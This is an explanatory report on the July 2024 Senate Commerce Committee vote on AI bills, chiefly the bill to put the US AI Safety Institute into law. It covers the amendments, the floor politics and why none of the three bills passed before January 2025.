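# The July 2024 Senate Commerce Committee vote on AI bills and what became of them

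## The institute and the three bills before the vote

On 31 July 2024 the US Senate's Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation approved ten bills on artificial intelligence. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the committee, wanted to advance the bills before the August recess. Ted Cruz of Texas, its senior Republican, objected to much of the package. One of the ten, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would have established the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) in law. AISI is a small Commerce Department body that tests AI systems and develops voluntary standards for them. The CREATE AI Act would have made permanent a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers. The VET AI Act would have had the government write guidelines for outside evaluators of AI systems.

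None of the three bills became law before the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its purpose. The department could do so without asking Congress because Congress had never created the institute.

### An institute without a statute

AISI grew out of Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The order gave the Commerce Department a series of tasks on AI, and within a week the department announced that its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would set up a safety institute to support that work. NIST, the federal government's measurement laboratory, publishes voluntary technical standards and does not regulate companies. Its scientists had studied machine learning and language processing for decades before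 ChatGPT made the subject a national priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*.

According to MeriTalk's *NIST to Launch AI Safety Institute*, the new body would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and give researchers environments in which to test for emerging risks. The U.S. Department of Commerce chose Elizabeth Kelly, a White House aide who had helped design the executive order, and Elham Tabassi to lead it. A consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and civil society groups followed in February 2024. In May, the department's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* announced a strategy for the institute and a plan to link it with its counterparts abroad.

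The institute had little money. The Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* put its budget at $10 million for fiscal year 2024, less than Britain, the European Union, Canada or Singapore had announced for their own institutes. Some members of Congress also had doubts about the science. Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Science Committee, led a letter asking NIST how the institute would fund research and check its quality. According to COSSA's *Congressional Leaders Seek Clarity and Commitment in NIST AI Safety Research Funding*, they complained that AI safety researchers too often cited one another, faced little rigorous criticism and could not agree on the scope of their field.

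No statute established AISI. It worked under the general powers that Congress had given NIST, which the Future of Life Institute's *National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)* lists by section of the US Code. Those powers were enough to open the institute but did not protect it. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order with a signature, and a department head can rename, redirect or close an office that exists only by departmental decision. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted stronger federal action on AI, warned of this risk.

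Biden later issued a second executive document, a national security directive that made AISI the government's "primary" contact for developers who volunteered their models for testing before and after release. Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (February 2025) reported that President Trump had ordered a review of all Biden-era national security memos, including this one.

AISI rested on an executive decision, and its supporters wanted Congress to establish it in statute. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* later made the fullest case for this, calling for permanent authorisation, adequate funding, and well-paid nonpartisan technical staff. Congress can grant permanent authorisation without the other two, and the Senate bill came close to doing so.

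### From markup to law

A bill in the Senate goes first to a committee, whose chair largely decides whether anything happens to it. If the chair schedules a markup, also called an executive session, members meet to amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Sponsors often offer a substitute, an amendment that replaces the bill's whole text, so the version members vote on may differ a good deal from the one introduced. Members vote either by roll call, which records how each of them voted, or by voice vote, in which they call out yes or no and no individual votes are recorded.

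After voting for a bill, the committee must still report it to the Senate by formally sending over the amended text. LegiScan's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) lists the bill's referral to committee on 18 April 2024 and the committee's order to report it on 31 July. Cantwell did not file the reported bill until 18 December, when the Congress had only weeks left.

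After that, the Senate and the House must pass identical text and the president must sign it, all within the same two-year Congress. Floor time is scarce, so sponsors of smaller bills try to attach their text to a must-pass bill, one that Congress expects to enact every year. The usual choice is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law. In *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), the law firm Mintz thought the bills were unlikely to pass that year by any other route. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, had already spoken of adding AI measures to a September funding bill or the December defence bill.

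### The Future of AI Innovation Act, before and after the substitute

Cantwell introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) with Todd Young of Indiana, John Hickenlooper of Colorado and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. GovInfo's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) lists its final backers as four Democrats, four Republicans and one independent, Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona. They had different aims for the bill. In the sponsors' announcement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI*, Young spoke of voluntary standards and a fertile environment for innovation, while Blackburn spoke of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which is in her state, and of using AI to detect fentanyl at the border. Lawyers at Covington, writing on the firm's blog Inside Global Tech, read the bill as being about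 innovation rather than regulation, and its text supports that reading.

AGORA's archive copy of the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) contains the April text. The U.S. Congress' print of the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) shows that text struck out with the substitute beneath it, along with amendments that senators added on the day of the vote.

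| | April 2024 text | Substitute, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for founding the institute | 1 year after enactment | 90 days after enactment |
| Mission | Voluntary best practices for assessing AI; technical help for federal agencies using AI; guidelines to promote standards and innovation | Voluntary best practices for assessing AI |
| Functions on the list | 20 | 7 |
| Aim of the institute's guidance | "safe development, deployment, and use" | "reliable and secure development, deployment, and use" |
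| Leadership | A director who answers to the head of NIST | No such post |
| Powers to hire staff, sign contracts and accept gifts | Yes, for the director | None specific to the institute |
| Testbed programme | Starts within 180 days, no end date | Starts within 1 year, ends after 7 years |
| New enforcement power | None | None |
| NIST's cap on special expert hires | Rises from 15 to 30 | Rises from 15 to 30 |
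| Money for the institute | No sum | No sum |

Replacing "safe" with "reliable and secure" was one of several similar changes. The April version defined red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws, with examples such as harmful outputs and undesirable behaviour, which the substitute removed. The institute's defensive security work was to address "risks and negative impacts" in the April version and "reliability" by July. The substitute also dropped measurement research on model safety, interpretability and privacy from the list of functions, along with guidelines for tracking incidents in which AI systems caused harm.

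The substitute still addressed dangerous capabilities. Both versions included a testbed programme, meaning facilities for rigorous and repeatable testing, that would draw on the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Both gave priority to autonomous cyberattack capabilities and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, with classified facilities where necessary. The substitute was more explicit about biology, directing officials to consider whether systems trained mainly on biological sequence data could help an AI system contribute to a pandemic or a biological weapon. But it narrowed the bill's broader idea of harm, which had covered bias, privacy and rights.

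The April version of the bill offered vendors of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, "the opportunity to voluntarily test" them. It also set out a programme of benchmarking accuracy and bias, looking for unexpected behaviour, and publishing reports for a general audience where officials thought it appropriate. The substitute kept the offer voluntary, extended it to vendors of AI agents and robots, and dropped the programme. It also exempted material that companies marked as confidential from public-records requests, and allowed only the company and the government testers to access it.

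The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, went through the substitute clause by clause in its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024). It accepted the confidentiality rule as necessary for voluntary cooperation but wanted an exception so that AISI could pass findings on national security to the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. It objected to language that had AISI "supporting" red-teaming and "coordinating" on testbeds, because it thought AISI needed the capacity to attack models itself. It also noted that the substitute no longer put anyone in charge of AISI. A later section still refers to the "Director of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute", a post that nothing in the new text creates.

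The figure of 30 is a cap on one special authority, from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, that lets NIST as a whole hire "critical technical experts" and set their pay. The group misread it as the number of people AISI could appoint, which it called extremely restrictive. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), a summary of the April text, describes the bill as adding 15 experts and extending the authority from 2027 to 2035. That increase was relative to existing law, so the substitute did not raise the cap above what the April bill had offered. The substitute did remove the institute director's separate power to hire ordinary full-time staff.

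Neither version authorised any money for AISI. An authorisation only permits spending, and the cash comes from separate appropriations laws, but supporters can cite a figure in the statute when budgets are written. A rival House bill named $10 million for its version of the institute. The only specific transfer in the substitute would have let NIST give a new nonprofit foundation, set up to support the agency, between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year from funds that Congress had already authorised. The foundation could raise private donations and pass them to NIST, which partly replaced the gift power in the April text. NIST would have had to reimburse the Energy Department for using the department's laboratories, unless officials waived the charge.

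Enactment would therefore have protected AISI only partly. A later administration would have needed Congress to rename it or shut it down, because the statute would have set its name, its mission and the duty to establish it. But an administration that disliked the institute could have kept it small, with no director and only the budget NIST chose to spare. The April text gave a closed list of 20 functions, which "are as follows", whereas the substitute said the institute's work would "include" seven, so officials could have added others.

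### Research computing and outside evaluators

Few universities can afford the computing power and data needed to train and study large models. The CREATE AI Act (S. 2714) would have established the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of both, and widened access for students and researchers. The National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, already had a pilot. Like AISI, the pilot existed because of the 2023 executive order, and the bill would have given it its own basis in law. SIIA, a trade association for software companies, endorsed both this bill and S. 4178.

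The VET AI Act (S. 4769), short for Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy AI, addressed who checks companies' claims about their AI. A developer that tests its own model has an interest in the result. According to Mintz's summary, NIST's director would have written voluntary guidelines and specifications for AI "assurance", covering both internal checks and impartial evaluation by a third party. An outside evaluator would look for errors in how a model works and in how its developer tested it, and would verify what the developer says it can do. Financial auditing is a rough analogy, but a major difference is that nobody would have had to commission or publish an evaluation.

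The two NIST bills overlapped slightly on third-party evaluation. In the substitute for S. 4178, one purpose of the testbeds was to encourage a "third-party ecosystem". The drafters also added evaluators to the institute's consortium, but they removed third-party evaluators from the list of groups that officials had to consult about the testbeds. Without common guidelines like those in the VET AI Act, two evaluators could examine the same model by different methods and reach results that customers could not compare.

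Mintz concluded that only one of the ten bills, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on non-consensual intimate images, would change substantive law, and that the rest concerned studies, coordination and training materials. That conclusion understates the value of permanence to AISI and the NAIRR pilot, but it is about right for AI companies, which would not have had to do anything differently under these three bills.

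### The weeks before the vote

The bills were modest, but they had trouble reaching a vote. The committee pulled AI bills from a markup in May, and more delays followed. At a hearing in July, Cantwell told reporters that she hoped to take up some AI bills at the end of the month, together with her data privacy bill, but would not say which AI bills. Axios noted that many AI markups had "been canceled in the recent past" and that few legislative days remained before the August recess. Pairing the AI bills with the privacy bill added a second set of disputes. Cruz called the privacy bill an aggressive regulation of the internet, and J.D. Vance, then a senator on the committee, said he was sceptical of AI regulation because it would entrench the largest technology companies.

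On 29 July, two days before the session, more than 45 organisations wrote to Cantwell, Cruz, Lucas and Lofgren, the party leaders on the two responsible committees, asking them to put AISI on a statutory basis. Eric Gastfriend's announcement, *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (2024), names the organisers as Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group he co-founded, and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. Amazon, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir signed, as did universities and the National Retail Federation. The signatories also included groups that often want tighter rules than the technology companies do, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute. Google and Anthropic were not among the signatories.

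The signatories made a commercial case. They said that many businesses were holding back from AI because they could not judge the risks of using it, and that shared standards would reassure them. They expected firms outside the technology industry to gain most, because those firms lacked the means to build tests themselves. The Federation of American Scientists (2024), another signatory, repeated this passage in its own statement. The signatories also argued that a statute would guarantee companies of all sizes a continuing voice in the standards, and that without a body like AISI the United States could lose leadership to countries already developing their own. They did not mention catastrophic risk or give a budget figure.

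Cantwell's staff publicised the letter the same day in *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*, and announced two new cosponsors from the committee, Democrat Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico and Republican Roger Wicker of Mississippi. Three of the committee's Republicans, Young, Blackburn and Wicker, had now put their names to the bill before Cruz and his colleagues met to amend it.

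## The committee session of 31 July 2024

The committee met at 10 a.m. with 33 bills and several nominations on its agenda. The day before, Cantwell and Cruz had still been negotiating over which bills to take up. Cruz had filed dozens of amendments, and an industry source told Axios that they could take hours. The whole session lasted just under two hours, as the captioned recording from Forbes shows. The Future of AI Innovation Act took less than twenty minutes of it, partly because Cantwell had accepted two of Cruz's amendments to the bill before the debate.

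### Cantwell's case and Cruz's

Cantwell presented the bill as help for American industry. She said it put no new requirements on companies and that AISI's guidelines would be voluntary. She told the committee that AI could add between $1.2 trillion and $3.8 trillion to the economy per decade. She also said that China was among the countries investing hundreds of billions of dollars to gain an advantage, and that Britain, Japan, Canada, Singapore and the European Union already had safety institutes. In the committee's release that day, *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, she added that the bill followed recommendations from the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts.

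The U.S. Congress print of S. 4178 supports her account. AISI could assess AI systems only with public information or information that companies volunteered. The bill was also stricter on China than her speech suggested. It barred organisations controlled or influenced by certain foreign governments, including China's, from using AISI's resources. It also excluded China from a planned alliance on technical standards until the US Trade Representative found that China was meeting its World Trade Organization commitments. The bill required a report on regulations that hinder AI innovation, which would be an unusual provision in a bill meant to regulate the industry.

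Her suggestion that AI developers and users would only have to comply with existing requirements fits the rest of the package less well. The AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, from Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would have made some organisations that use AI in decisions about credit, jobs or health care send transparency reports to the Commerce Department. It would also have required detailed risk assessments from companies deploying "critical-impact" AI, according to Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy. These requirements seem to conflict with Mintz's view that only the TAKE IT DOWN Act would change substantive law.

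Cruz objected to this bill too, and proposed an amendment to limit its enforcement to critical infrastructure. Thune, then the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, opposed him and called the bill a light-touch alternative to Biden's executive order. He said such orders "come and go with every administration". The committee rejected the amendment by voice vote.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI* gives Cruz's opening statement as prepared. In it, he accused the industry of regulatory capture, meaning that companies gain control of the rules that are supposed to bind them. He said wealthy AI entrepreneurs exaggerate the danger of their own products, place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud the new bureaucracy. He called the existential dangers "all theoretical" and said the resulting rules would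 shield large firms from competition and drive innovation to China. He wanted AI law to be "incremental and targeted", and offered his own TAKE IT DOWN Act as the model.

Large firms did support the package. OpenAI had endorsed S. 4178 and the CREATE AI Act, and Google backed the VET AI Act, according to *Senate Commerce Committee advances several bills on AI* on the technology news site FedScoop. But rules protect big companies from smaller competitors mainly by imposing costs that only big companies can afford, and S. 4178 imposed no such costs.

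Cruz made a better argument later in the session, that NIST's guidance might start out voluntary and become binding once other agencies adopted it. That can happen, but it would take a separate decision by another agency, and NIST had already published its risk management framework without this bill. He also said AISI would be "run by White House political officials and members of big tech". Elizabeth Kelly, its first head, had come from the White House. But the bill left AISI under NIST's director and gave companies places only in an advisory consortium, alongside academics, federal laboratories and civil society groups.

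Cantwell's reply on theoretical dangers was weak because her examples had little to do with existential risk. She said that AI threats were already here, but cited insurers using personal data to set prices and alleged that Uber charged more when a rider's phone battery was low. Cruz named cybersecurity vulnerabilities as a risk worth guarding against now, and these were among the first things the bill required the government's testbeds to look for.

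### Cruz's amendments to the institute's bill

A senator who files an amendment still has to call it up before the committee will vote on it. Cruz called up three of his amendments to S. 4178, and all three failed.

| Proposal | Effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement of the whole bill | Ten-year moratorium on AI regulations in the 2023 executive order, the White House's AI Bill of Rights and similar documents; Congress to approve all major Commerce Department AI rules | Never called up |
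| Removal of the institute | Delete the provision establishing AISI | Never called up |
| Congress's authorisation | No presidential regulation or oversight of the AI sector unless an act of Congress explicitly allowed it | Never called up |
| Cruz 1 | No compulsory environmental or climate assessments of AI | Failed, 12–14 |
| Cruz 3 | Repeal of the 2023 executive order | Failed, 12–14 |
| Cruz 10 | Both houses of Congress to approve any agreement with a foreign government on regulating private-sector AI | Failed, 11–15 |
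| Section 304 of the reported bill | Federal agencies may not promote certain equity and bias measures | Accepted without debate |

The law firm DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024) describes the amendments on removing AISI and on Congress's authorisation as part of Cruz's unsuccessful effort. The amendments did fail, but the committee did not vote them down, so it never voted on whether AISI should be in the bill at all.

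On Cruz 1, Cruz argued that NIST's framework listed environmental impacts among the risks of generative AI, and that agencies adopting it would soon demand an environmental assessment of every AI product. Cantwell responded by defending standards in general, which she said affect about 93% of world trade. She did not mention that none of the functions the bill gave AISI concerned the environment.

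A later exchange that morning also counts against Cruz's prediction. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed amending the VET AI Act to create a NIST consortium that would work out how to measure AI's energy use and environmental effects, with voluntary reporting by developers. John Hickenlooper, the act's Democratic sponsor, said the idea needed wider agreement first. Markey withdrew it, admitting that he did not have the votes. If a committee with a Democratic majority would not pass voluntary reporting, compulsory assessments were unlikely to come soon.

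In the debate on Cruz 3, Cruz contrasted Biden's order with the Clinton administration's light-touch approach to the early internet, which he credited for the American economy outgrowing Europe's. He noted that the new Republican platform promised to repeal the order and predicted that Trump would rescind it on his first day back in office, which Trump did. Cantwell replied that the order did not appear in any of the bills before the committee, and that she wanted agencies to move faster on AI, for instance to improve storm and wildfire forecasts. Every Republican who voted supported the amendment, including Todd Young, Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker, who sponsored S. 4178. Their votes were consistent with their sponsorship, because a bill that repealed the order and also wrote AISI into law would have given the institute its own basis in statute.

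Cruz 10 arose from AISI's work abroad. Cruz complained that the Commerce Department had signed a non-binding agreement with Britain's AI safety institute and published almost nothing about it. At first he said that his amendment only made agencies notify Congress. When Cantwell said that major agreements should come before Congress, Cruz read out the text, which required both houses to pass a joint resolution of approval. Cantwell objected that American and Japanese officials would then need Congress's permission to study composite aircraft materials together. It was a poor example because the amendment covered only agreements on the oversight and regulation of private-sector AI. Cruz had forecast a party-line vote, but Young voted with the Democrats.

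### Sections 304 and 305

The committee did not discuss the amendment that later caused the most trouble. Klobuchar moved to approve S. 4178 with nine amendments, which she identified by number, and the committee approved them together. The nine included "Cruz 4" and "Cruz 5", one of which became section 304.

Section 304 gave the White House seven days after enactment to issue a directive to federal agencies. The directive had to prohibit any agency rule, policy or guidance that would "require, recommend, promote, or encourage" any of 13 listed ideas. Nine of them are about race and sex in general, for example that some races are better than others by nature, or that racism and sexism are basic to the country. The other four are about AI and other automated systems:

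- that designers should build systems "in an equitable way" that prevents disparate impacts, which are outcomes that fall more heavily on one group even where nobody intended it;
- that they should modify input data for the same purpose;
- that they should assess a system for disparate impact or equity before putting it to use;
- that agencies should review developers' data to make sure it fits the agency's view of bias or misinformation and contains nothing contrary to the government's position.

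Press accounts of the amendment differed. MeriTalk mentioned only the clauses on race and sex, which made the amendment sound symbolic. Transformer quoted the AI clauses and correctly identified federal agencies as the target. IT Brew, a trade newsletter, wrote that the directive would bar generative AI from promoting the idea that certain people, or the country, are racist, but Section 304 put no limits on companies or on what a chatbot could produce. A firm selling hiring software could have gone on testing it for bias against women, but no federal agency, including NIST and therefore AISI, could have advised the firm to do so. The bill would have given AISI a permanent legal footing while forbidding it to recommend one of the standard checks for discrimination.

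Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University data scientist who had worked on the AI Bill of Rights as a White House adviser, said in a tweet quoted by IT Brew that the amendment destroyed Cantwell's bill and "guts the AI EO", along with the White House budget office's guidance on AI and any future federal action. His claim about future federal action goes too far, because agencies could still have tested models for cyberattack or bioweapons capabilities, and the amendment left AISI's other functions unchanged. He was largely right about discrimination. Section 304 made no exception even for agencies that enforce civil rights law, and a later president could not simply have withdrawn the directive, because it would have been required by statute.

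Nobody debated the amendment, so Cruz did not have to defend it that morning, but his other remarks make his reasons fairly clear. He listed the "amplification and exacerbation of historical, societal and systemic biases" among the "extraordinary" risks in NIST's framework. During the debate on the Thune-Klobuchar bill, he warned that the Biden administration could use policies from the executive order and the AI Bill of Rights to censor speech. The ban on reviewing data for misinformation directly addresses his concern about censorship.

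A spokesperson for the committee's Democrats told FedScoop, in a statement that IT Brew reprinted, that Cantwell accepted Cruz's amendment "rather than giving the senator a platform to amplify divisive rhetoric" and holding up the committee. The spokesperson said there would be "many opportunities to fix the legislation" and that the other Republican senators supported accepting the amendment. Cantwell probably had the votes to defeat it, since the Democrats defeated every other Cruz amendment to the bill that came to a vote. Accepting it saved time and perhaps some Republican goodwill, but she risked never getting a chance to fix the bill, and section 304 was still in the text in December.

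Section 305 dealt with "temporary fellows", which the bill defined as anyone working for an agency who is not a federal employee, including contractors and consultants. Before a fellow did any AI work under the act, the fellow and the head of the agency would have had to certify that the fellow would not perform inherently governmental functions, meaning work that only government officials may do. Each agency's inspector general would have checked every year how many fellows the agency used, what they did and who paid them.

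Section 305 was probably Cruz's other accepted amendment. It fits his complaint about industry people inside government, which a senior Republican aide had also made to Axios the day before, and Transformer reported that "several" of his amendments had passed. But Cruz spoke of companies' former employees, while section 305 covers people who are not on the government's payroll. The section does not name its author, and the same motion included amendments from Ted Budd, Brian Schatz and Young, so one of them may have written it. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) includes the audits again but has no counterpart to section 304's ban on equity measures.

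### The votes

The Senate Commerce Committee's record of the session (2024) lists S. 4178 and the VET AI Act as passing by voice vote and the CREATE AI Act as passing 19 to 7.

The CREATE AI Act was the only one of the three to get a roll-call vote on passage. Before that vote, Cruz proposed an amendment to stop agencies from putting Americans' data into the research resource without their written consent. Cantwell said the bill covered only public, anonymised data, and the amendment failed 12 to 14. The Forbes captions show six senators voting no on passage, all Republicans: Cruz, Budd, Deb Fischer, Dan Sullivan, Eric Schmitt and Cynthia Lummis.

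It is uncertain who cast the seventh no vote. J.D. Vance, by then Trump's running mate, is the obvious candidate because the captions show no answer after the clerk called his name. But they also show 20 senators voting yes, one more than the official count. Either Vance voted no and the captions include one yes too many, or he did not vote and another senator's no appears in the captions as a yes.

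No list of names exists for the vote on S. 4178, the AISI bill, so it is hard to say how much opposition it faced. The amendment votes are a poor guide, since three of the bill's own sponsors sided with Cruz on two of them. The committee had 13 Republicans, including those three sponsors. The other ten could all have opposed the bill without changing the result, or the opposition could have been only Cruz and a few allies. The committee did not explain the vote later either. The U.S. Congress record shows that Cantwell reported the bill in December without a written report.

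Accounts differ on how many AI bills the committee approved that day. MeriTalk counted eight, FedScoop nine and DLA Piper ten, while a same-day report by Axios named only six. The numbers differ because the sources disagree about which of the approved bills were AI bills. DLA Piper's ten include the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers real intimate images as well as AI-generated ones, and the Promoting United States Leadership in Standards Act, which concerns American participation in setting technical standards. MeriTalk left out both. In her opening statement, Cantwell announced eight AI bills and then described nine, including the standards bill but not the TAKE IT DOWN Act. FedScoop's figure may come from that list.

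Just before the committee adjourned, Cruz said he had let several bills through by voice vote to keep things moving, but that many "still need considerable work". He said he would not support a number of them on the Senate floor until that work was done, but did not name them. His position mattered because the Senate usually passes smaller bills by unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse.

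## How the bills died by January 2025

After the committee's vote, the three bills had five months to pass both chambers before the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025. The August recess was about to start, and campaigning would take up much of the autumn. Supporters therefore aimed for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress, when members would have to deal with two large bills. One was the defence authorisation act (NDAA), which Congress had passed every year for six decades, as Schumer reminded the Senate (Congressional Record, 2024). The other was a bill to fund the government beyond 20 December.

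The defence bill looked more promising. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) says that most of the successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has come through it. AISI also had a supporter among the bill's managers in Roger Wicker, the senior Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee and a cosponsor of S. 4178. On 20 September, Wicker and the committee's Democratic chair, Jack Reed, filed a package of 93 amendments for the coming talks with the House. *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package with AI Provisions* (Akin, 2024) says that both parties, the Senate's leaders and the committees responsible for each subject supported these amendments. The committee responsible for AISI was Commerce, where Cruz was the senior Republican.

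### The House's version of the institute

The House already had a rival bill by then, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497). It came from the two Californians who led the House's AI task force, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu. The House Science Committee approved it on 11 September, two days after its introduction. AIP's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists eight Democratic and three Republican cosponsors and records no further action. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI endorsed the bill, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024).

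The House Science Committee approved nine AI bills that day, including the House version of the CREATE AI Act (H.R. 5077), which it first amended to give the National Science Foundation more flexibility in running the research resource and to encourage partners outside the federal government (DLA Piper, 2024). Both chambers now had committee-approved bills for NAIRR and AISI. None of the nine bills was equivalent to the VET AI Act. The closest one listed in the committee's *Science Committee Passes Nine Bills to Support the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence* would have had NIST catalogue the ways developers describe their systems, but would not have provided guidelines for outside evaluators.

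The two bills on the institute differed in more than its name, as the Future of Life Institute's comparison shows.

| | H.R. 9497 (House) | S. 4178 substitute (Senate) |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute |
| Mission | Measurement science and voluntary standards for AI reliability, robustness, resilience, security and safety | Voluntary best practices for assessing AI |
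| Head | NIST's director or a designee | Not specified |
| Testing | Evaluations and benchmarking, including red-teaming | Assessments, support for red-teaming, and a testbed programme |
| Functions missing from the other bill | Helping agencies reduce AI risks; assessing economic and national security risks | Tools against attacks on AI systems; detecting and labelling synthetic content |
| Money | $10 million for fiscal year 2025 | No sum |
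| Special expert hires | Up to 15, until 2029 | NIST-wide cap of 30, until 2035 |
| End date | 6 years after enactment | None for the institute; 7 years for the testbeds |
| Information from companies | No government, federal or state, may use it to regulate the company that supplied it | Exempt from public-records requests |
| Equity ban and audits of temporary fellows | No | Yes (sections 304 and 305) |

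The House removed "safety" from the institute's name but kept it in the mission, while the Senate substitute did the reverse. A compromise on the name would probably have been easy, since Todd Young, the Senate bill's lead Republican, said in December that he was "happy to call it something else".

Other differences would have been harder to settle. Senators would have had to give up the testbeds and a permanent institute if they took the House text. They would also have had to accept its rule against using companies' information to regulate them, which the Future of Life Institute called "highly risky" because it would apply even if testing revealed an urgent danger. Taking the Senate text would have meant dropping that rule, along with the House bill's expiry date and its $10 million. The House would also have had to accept section 304, the ban on federal agencies promoting certain equity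 and bias measures, which House Democrats would have had good reason to resist.

The $10 million would only have matched what Congress had already given AISI for 2024, and it would still have needed a separate appropriation. Bill Foster, a Democrat on the House task force, thought lack of money was the effort's main weakness. "If it doesn't come with more money, it's just noise," he said in NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*.

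### The appeals of October and November

On 21 October the Information Technology Industry Council and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had organised the July letter, wrote again, this time to the four party leaders of the House and Senate, who could add a provision to a must-pass bill. More than 60 organisations signed, more than in July. The new signatories included Google and Anthropic, but the Future of Life Institute, which had signed the July letter, did not sign this one.

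In the letter, ITI and ARI (2024) asked Congress to fund AISI and authorise it before the end of the year. They named both bills without choosing between them, and urged the chambers to agree on a text that covered pre-release testing of AI systems. They gave no budget figure and did not mention section 304. Much of their case was about foreign competition. They argued that other countries were founding their own institutes and that the United States risked "letting other countries write the rules".

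In November, the Stanford AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and a colleague went to Congress to press for a vote on the research resource bill, the CREATE AI Act, according to Semafor's *A plan to democratize access to powerful AI tools*.

Schumer and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, were already discussing a package. On election day, Axios' *AI regulation faces tough path post-election* (2024) named the CREATE AI Act and S. 4178 among the research bills the two chambers hoped to pass. Disputes over bias, disinformation, copyright and jobs would wait until the following year.

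After the election, the institute's supporters had a new reason to hurry, because Trump had promised to repeal the order AISI was based on. Obernolte, a Republican, told NOTUS he was "highly confident" that at least part of his bill would advance, through the NDAA or otherwise. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who had joined the Senate bill the week before, argued that federal agencies could not each hire their own AI experts and should share those at NIST. Lieu said the legislation had "a reasonable shot".

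Their party had less reason to bargain than they did, because Republicans had won the White House and the Senate, were about to keep the House, and could wait eight weeks to write AI bills without Democratic help. Axios (2024) reported a week after the election that 24 legislative days remained and that Senate Democrats mainly wanted to use them to confirm Biden's judges. It called the NDAA the only thing driving action on AI and listed the CREATE AI Act among the leading candidates for inclusion.

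### The defence bill and the spending bill

Negotiators released the final NDAA on 7 December without any of the three bills. The package that Johnson and Schumer had been working on "didn't materialize", according to Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024). The AI provisions in the NDAA were almost all about defence. They included pilot projects for shipyards and biotechnology, and an AI Security Center inside the National Security Agency. The NDAA also required a Pentagon council to identify AI models that could endanger national security if an adversary obtained them, according to K&L Gates' *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025). That requirement overlaps a little with AISI's interest in dangerous capabilities, but it did nothing for the civilian institute. Mintz (2024) thought these were probably the only AI provisions that the 118th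 Congress would pass.

Schumer blamed Senate Republicans. He said he and Johnson had agreed to get AI legislation done that year, but that they chose to walk away after the election, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024). This is one side's account, and an agreement to pass something falls well short of an agreed text. Schumer himself described his talks with Johnson as continuing.

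Axios reported more specifically that several AI measures were left out of the must-pass bills because Cruz and a few other Republican senators, whom it did not name, resisted them. Cruz was about to become chairman of the Commerce Committee, and his position had hardly changed since July. He saw the AI bills, including S. 4178, as an extension of Biden's and the Democrats' regulatory approach.

Young disagreed. He promised to reintroduce the bill and offered to edit it for anyone with concerns, but also said nobody had ever made "a substantive objection" to it. That claim is hard to reconcile with the amendment Cruz had filed for the July session, which would have deleted AISI from the bill.

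Johnson may have had his own reasons for keeping the NDAA narrow. When he turned down an antisemitism bill, he said the NDAA would be "strictly limited to matters pertaining to national security", according to Jewish Insider's *How the Antisemitism Awareness Act fell apart* (2024). He did not apply that rule strictly, since the final text authorised up to $500 million for regional technology hubs. A civilian programme could therefore get in if enough negotiators wanted it.

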